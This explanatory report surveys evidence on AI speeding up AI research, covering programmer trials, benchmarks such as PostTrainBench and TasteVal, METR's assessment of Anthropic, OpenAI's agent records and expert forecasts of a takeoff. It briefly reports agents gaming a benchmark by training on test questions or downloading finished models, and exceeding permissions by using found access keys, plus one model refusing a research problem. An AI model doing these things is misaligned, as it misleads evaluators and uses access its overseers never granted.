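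METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase) and by 4% for the new participants (15% reduction to 9% increase). Both results are consistent with no effect.

By then the trial had become hard to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks are like that and the other half take two hours either way. AI would then cut the average time per task from 11 hours to two, but if the programmer submitted only the second kind,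 the trial would find no benefit.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one but calls the data very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite and calls the acceleration from newer models material, though this judgement relies heavily on interviews. Both trials timed people maintaining existing software, which is only part of what AI researchers do.

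### Agents with a score to improve

In most tests of AI working alone, the AI tries to improve a numerical score that a computer calculates. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many such tests. An early example is RE-Bench, in which agents and human experts attempt seven machine learning engineering problems under time limits.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Ben Rank and colleagues, covers a larger part of a developer's work. It gives an agent a small language model that has only learned to predict text, and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to make the model good at a particular test. The benchmark uses four models and seven tests, which include mathematics, coding and health questions. Models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. On a test of using software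 tools, however, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to score 89%, higher than Google's own version.

Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The developers had no ten-hour limit, but the agent had to improve only one score, while the developers were building general assistants. The 23.2% figure is also old for this field, since it covers agents from March 2026 or earlier. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that got better results by giving the agent a more structured way of working.

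Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Automatic marking makes an experiment easy to repeat, but an agent may raise its score without doing the research.

AI agents have also entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counted four recent contributions from agents by April 2026. METR used the contest's long record of human work to estimate that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It proposes comparing people and agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to give better value than agents. The Decoder points out that this comparison leaves out the usual arrangement, in which people and AI work together.

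Anthropic ran a similar experiment on AI safety. In April 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues set agents to work in parallel on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A computer scored each method by how well the strong model then performed, and the agents beat the human researchers in what Kirgis and colleagues call a bounded comparison. People chose the problem and the score, so the experiment did not test whether agents could make those choices in safety research.

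### Choosing experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming, using eight new research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100 and 120 hours in total.

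Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach it

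The multiplier compares how many hours of computation the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. Its average multiplier on the other seven was 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

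The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because extra compute adds little late in an attempt. Suppose the expert ends with a score of 1, and scores rise by 0.1 with each doubling of compute. A model that is always 0.1 ahead finishes only 10% higher, but it matches the expert's final score with half the compute. The multiplier is more relevant to whether a shortage of chips would stop a takeoff, while the final score is a better measure of how good the solutions are.

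None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained none either. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the better models did. The eight problems probably do not reward invention within 40 hours of computation, so they provide little evidence about whether AI is capable of it.

The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also depended on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance. The experts never tried the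 problems with hidden scoring, so they might have done worse too.

Choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding research compute. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out when they estimated that AI's contribution was still too small for progress to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn included it and found that progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range, provided AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and would not do so anywhere in the range if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that a skill measured on one chip improves just as fast in research that uses thousands.

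### Whole research projects

Choosing the next experiment is easier when somebody else has defined the problem and how to score it. To test whole projects, some developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Its developers sent three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

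Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the ones accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead use what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's own authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by adjusting its weights. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions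 from tables has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for chips and full internet access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agent's first paper a 2 ("reject") and its second a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents were good at engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results, although nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Most of the problems came later, when the agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after poor results, and settled for something less ambitious. In the project on personality, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration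 but stopped after five.

The agent on the second question tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

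Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software to check whether their set-up had caused the earlier failure. That agent spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, much of it before it began to scale up a solution, and again made no new contribution.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers have publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, and they acknowledge that this view might have influenced their design or their reading of the logs. The comparison also disadvantages the agents, because the original authors had spent months on their work and no human newcomer attempted the same questions in six days. More time would probably not have got these papers accepted, since the agents left much of their budget unused. But a newcomer's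 paper might also have failed, so the rejections do not show how far the agents were behind a competent person.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Models | Who set the task | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The programmers | Time taken | 19% longer with AI |
| *PostTrainBench* | Agents up to March 2026 | The benchmark's designers | Automatic test score | 23.2%, against 51.1% for developers' versions |
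| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Authors of unpublished papers | The authors' reviews | Two rejections |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Opus 5.5 (best of 20) | The benchmark's designers | Compute needed to match the best expert | 2.3 times as efficient |

The age of the models explains part of the spread, but not the difference between the last two rows. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model used for the rejected papers, and estimated its multiplier at 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), so it was roughly level with the best experts. The same model could therefore choose experiments about as well as a specialist when each one returned a clear score, but it failed to produce a publishable paper when it had to decide for itself what evidence would settle the question.

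The human standards also differed. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts worked under the same limits as the models, while the rejected papers had to meet the standard of a leading conference. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole gap to how open-ended the work was.

A person set the problem in every row of the table. AI Scientist-v2 came up with its own ideas, but only a few workshop reviewers judged them. So there is almost no good evidence on whether AI can choose problems worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn consider this skill part of research taste but did not test it.

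How much this matters for a takeoff depends on where AI progress comes from. If most of it comes from improving measurable results, such as the cost of training, agents are already close to doing the central work, and a narrow acceleration could begin before they can write a good paper. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, the rejected papers are better evidence of how close agents are. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. They plan to repeat their test with newer models, which would show whether the weaknesses they found are disappearing as quickly as the multiplier is rising.

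### Testing the compute bottleneck

None of these experiments was designed to settle whether a shortage of chips would stop a takeoff, and Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence on that question mixed. The most direct test would follow Ho and Whitfill's suggestion to allocate compute at random. A company would form comparable research teams with the same staffing and AI assistance, then give them very different amounts of compute.

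Suppose labour and compute count equally at the start. If labour and compute are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, a team with 16 times the compute does about 6 times as much effective research, and one with 64 times the compute does about 20 times as much. If they are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, the same increases in compute produce about 1.9 and 2.0 times as much research. By the same arithmetic, if they are complements, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would soon stop helping.

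The reverse experiment would hold compute fixed and add AI labour. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something like this on a small scale by making Claude Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference. A larger version would use many more problems, then test the best methods in much larger training runs. If methods found with little compute kept working at large scale, a shortage of chips would slow a takeoff less.

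## What AI companies' internal data show

Experiments test AI on prepared problems. AI companies can also see how fast their models are improving, how much code their staff produce, and how often AI agents finish the jobs researchers give them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures, and Anthropic let METR inspect private records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers had access from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back relevant information in a few cases.

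The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. If a fixed number of points corresponds to a doubling of task length, as in the rule of thumb Naam reports, then gaining points twice as fast means task length doubles twice as often. A year that used to bring a fourfold increase in task length would now bring a sixteenfold one.

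METR's overall judgement is more uncertain than the statistical interval implies. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR says the estimate may be too high because the index concentrates on work that is easy to check, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, making later progress look fast by comparison. It may also be too low, since some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

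Anthropic's slow start is a serious worry. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the acceleration in the company's public record came from catching up with the leading developers. OpenAI's measurements offer some support for this. The recent pace of leading models in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* is only 17% above Epoch AI's longer-run estimate. The two estimates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, but the difference would probably be larger if every leading company had doubled its pace.

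Much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the acceleration as 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

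### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it gains an extra year of progress at the old pace every year, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of that extra year. Without AI, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Across METR's range for the speedup, AI would contribute between 0.24 and 1.6 extra years of progress per year. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share has grown since the acceleration began.

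The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic began adding training compute faster. METR, which had the company's compute figures for many kinds of training, is confident that any such speedup was too small to explain the scores. Its conclusion fits Kaplan's account, in which better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. Training compute may still have kept growing and contributing at its old rate, and extra staff and more chips for experiments may also have helped.

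The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result and METR's may partly reflect the same thing, because running Claude on research tasks is a large and growing expense. But their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI, and outsiders have little chance of separating the causes when a company spends more on everything at once.

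METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, research compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also did not find strong diminishing returns, and it concludes that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. It has little confidence in this view because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

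The finding is good evidence against a plateau at Anthropic within a year. It has less bearing on the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe, because a company can have enough research compute to keep improving its models but too little to keep speeding up that improvement.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and several did.

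Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more detailed data.

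Readers can therefore see the main trend in the index but must trust METR on the causes and the outlook. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

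There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and is not paid for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

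### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 useful fixes to one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, which the company had not planned to spend on it.

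Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and finds that researchers become more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles output. The assumption about quality is the weak point. If half the new code is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold and output by about 60%. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

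Other figures in *When AI builds itself* concern research more directly. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples are useful for comparing models with one another and with people, but real training runs would not speed up nearly as much, because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

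Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Selecting moments when the researcher had chosen poorly favours the models. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude has therefore become better at catching mistakes, but its suggestions would still have made most of these good decisions worse.

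### What staff say about their productivity

Employees' estimates of their own gains have risen much faster than the measured pace of progress. The forum user wunan quotes a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain. The later figures come from Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff and from the informal polls that The Indian Express describes.

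| Date | Model | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times (average) |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | about 12 times (average) |

METR regards the October polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them on Slack with little effort. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR's 2025 trial also showed that programmers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate of only about 1.6 times for the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

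The surveys could be roughly right about individuals without contradicting METR's estimate for the company. If λ is 0.5 in the growth equation, quadrupling effective labour only doubles the pace. A twelvefold gain would produce METR's 1.9 if λ were about 0.26. Most of the extra labour would then be wasted, perhaps because researchers were waiting for experiments or for one another.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much to them as the full team without agents, then they value the agents as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. The second answer implies that the agents are worth about a 43% increase in computing power. These trades are hypothetical too, but the question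 is better because it makes people think about what they would lose, and the implied gains are far below fourfold.

### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

OpenAI reported figures on its agents' work in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and in a November update subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Before June, agents in the research organisation worked less in total than the humans did, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

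Agents can do a lot of work without making much progress, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether they succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

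Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

People still provide most of the direction. In the first half of 2026, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers run more experiments than they used to, but OpenAI also has much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase is not due to the agents alone.

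### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used these records to estimate an 80% time horizon for real research work. He gets nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are about six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff. He argues that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict.

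The comparison is informative but inexact. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI bases its estimates on a researcher who knows the project well, a task it counts as one hour might count as several hours at METR. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

The choice of 80% matters even more. Applying METR's formula for success rates to OpenAI's two published task lengths, and treating each range as its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

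| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, as Naam says. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. METR's and OpenAI's horizons are also closer at 50%, where METR's longest, 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The two 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour minimum in the underlying data.

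The 50% and 80% horizons can diverge because the success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail many short ones. Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague instruction, a broken tool or a kind of work the agent is bad at. If a tenth of requests were bound to fail regardless of length, the agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On October's curve, these failures would cut its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about six, but its 50% horizon by less than a third.

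Task selection could distort the trend in either direction. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. They may also learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, which raises it. A benchmark avoids both problems by keeping the tasks fixed, but it leaves out the vagueness of real jobs.

Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon does not mean an agent can be left alone with nine hours of real research. This matters for supervision because, at 80% reliability, someone still has to check the work about every 15 minutes. His figures are a weaker guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with a person correcting it. Used this way, AI can double a company's pace without doing any long tasks unsupervised.

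### Whether public discoveries have sped up

If AI were making research much faster, discoveries might also be arriving faster outside AI companies. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR research note from August 2026. They gathered public records of discoveries in several fields and checked whether the rate had changed around January 2026.

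Security flaws in software showed the clearest change. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The number for the file-transfer program cURL rose from nine to 36 in under half a year. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones, and flaws that attackers are known to have exploited increased less than either, though records of attacks often lag.

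In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to one large preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more progress. AI had also helped solve a few problems from well-known lists. This part of the study is already out of date, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later.

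The records closest to AI research, which track improvements to algorithms, show no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI had made five credited contributions, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

Cunningham and Rush call this something of a puzzle, because AI systems do well in experiments on similar problems. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Another is that a developer that finds a more efficient way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has also deliberately limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model will help with building language models. The flat public record is therefore compatible with a doubling of pace inside Anthropic, but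 it is evidence against the idea that anyone with access to a leading model can already speed up algorithmic research.

### One doubling or a continuing acceleration

METR's figure of 1.9 compares average progress in two periods. It would be the same whether Anthropic's pace jumped once and then stayed constant or rose all year and was still rising. For example, a pace that climbed evenly from its old level in October 2025 to 2.8 times that level a year later would average 1.9 times the old level.

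If a company's pace of progress doubles once, it makes two years of progress at the old pace every year from then on. Its progress is still steady, but with a shorter doubling time. If the pace instead doubled every year, the company would make two years of progress at the old pace in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third.

A year of data is barely enough to distinguish a constant faster pace from a rising one. Halfway through the year, a constant pace of 1.9 times the old rate would have produced as much progress as 0.95 years at the old rate, and an evenly rising pace about 0.73 years' worth. The difference is about three points on an index that used to rise 14 points a year. Successive estimates of the acceleration have increased from at least 1.5, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 and then 1.9. A pace that was still rising would produce this pattern,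 but all three estimates lie within METR's confidence interval.

AI's share of the acceleration has grown, which is the best sign of a continuing loop. But AI may have been replacing other sources of progress that were running out, which would raise its share without any further increase in pace. Anthropic has also been adding outside resources throughout, so its record cannot show whether the loop would meet the stricter test of self-sustaining acceleration.

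People may also limit the pace of progress. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code, and it has since added an automated reviewer. The company expects AI to take over most of the work while people keep choosing directions and judging results. It thinks progress would still compound, because most advances come from trying many small improvements. If it is wrong about that, Anthropic's pace could double and then stay there until AI learned to choose directions as well.

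OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, Infobae reports that pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

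## Forecasts and how they have fared

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled surprised many forecasters of AI progress, including some who had long expected a fast takeoff. Several of them have since moved their forecast dates forward by years. The weight these new dates deserve depends partly on how accurate the earlier forecasts were.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, is now three years old. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. About 300 people answered each of the three questions about an intelligence explosion.

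Respondents to one question judged the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in those systems will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

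For the other two questions, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent thought that technological progress was then likely to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years (80%) but unlikely to do so within two (20%). The median estimates for the arrival of machines vastly better than people at all professions were 60% within thirty years and 10% within two.

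Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, collectively gave an even chance of its arriving by 2047. Others were asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and collectively gave an even chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. By comparison, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only 13 years since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

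Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey round "should be out soon" (reply to AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them. The 2023 answers predate reasoning models and nearly all the experiments on AI doing AI research, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

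METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with eight experts and ten superforecasters, people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy. The organisations asked participants for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would mean progress at three times the earlier rate. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

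The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, while the experts' barely changed. The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. With so few participants, a different group might have given quite different medians.

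The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that round, 63 of them computer scientists. Most of the others were economists, industry professionals or staff at policy think tanks.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2040 and a 25% chance of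 one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The panel has underestimated the pace of progress on several nearer-term questions. In the same round, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert thought the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

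The Millennium Prize problems are seven of the most important problems in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the 60% is spread evenly over the period, the chance of it happening in the first 14 months was only about 7%. One such surprise would mean little, but the panel also underestimated progress in programming. This is a reason to distrust its caution about work that computers can check. It is a weaker reason to distrust the 2050 date for AGI, because AGI as defined also requires skill at much messier work.

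Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed the panel's forecasts of AI progress. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched each of several scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and *Introducing LEAP* presented these figures as the chances of each scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after critics noticed the mistake.

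Two official studies give no probabilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes scenarios for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, continued growth and a sharp acceleration as plausible. These scenarios help governments plan for more than one future, but nobody can score them afterwards because almost any outcome would fit one of them.

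### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known detailed forecast of a fast takeoff. It is a narrative with two endings, and in one of them the developers slow down. The title misled many readers, because 2027 was the year the authors thought most likely, while their median dates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every later year less thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also thinks the event will probably happen after 2028.

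Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have repeatedly revised their median forecast dates. They define an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher meets a stronger version of this test, applied to all research staff.

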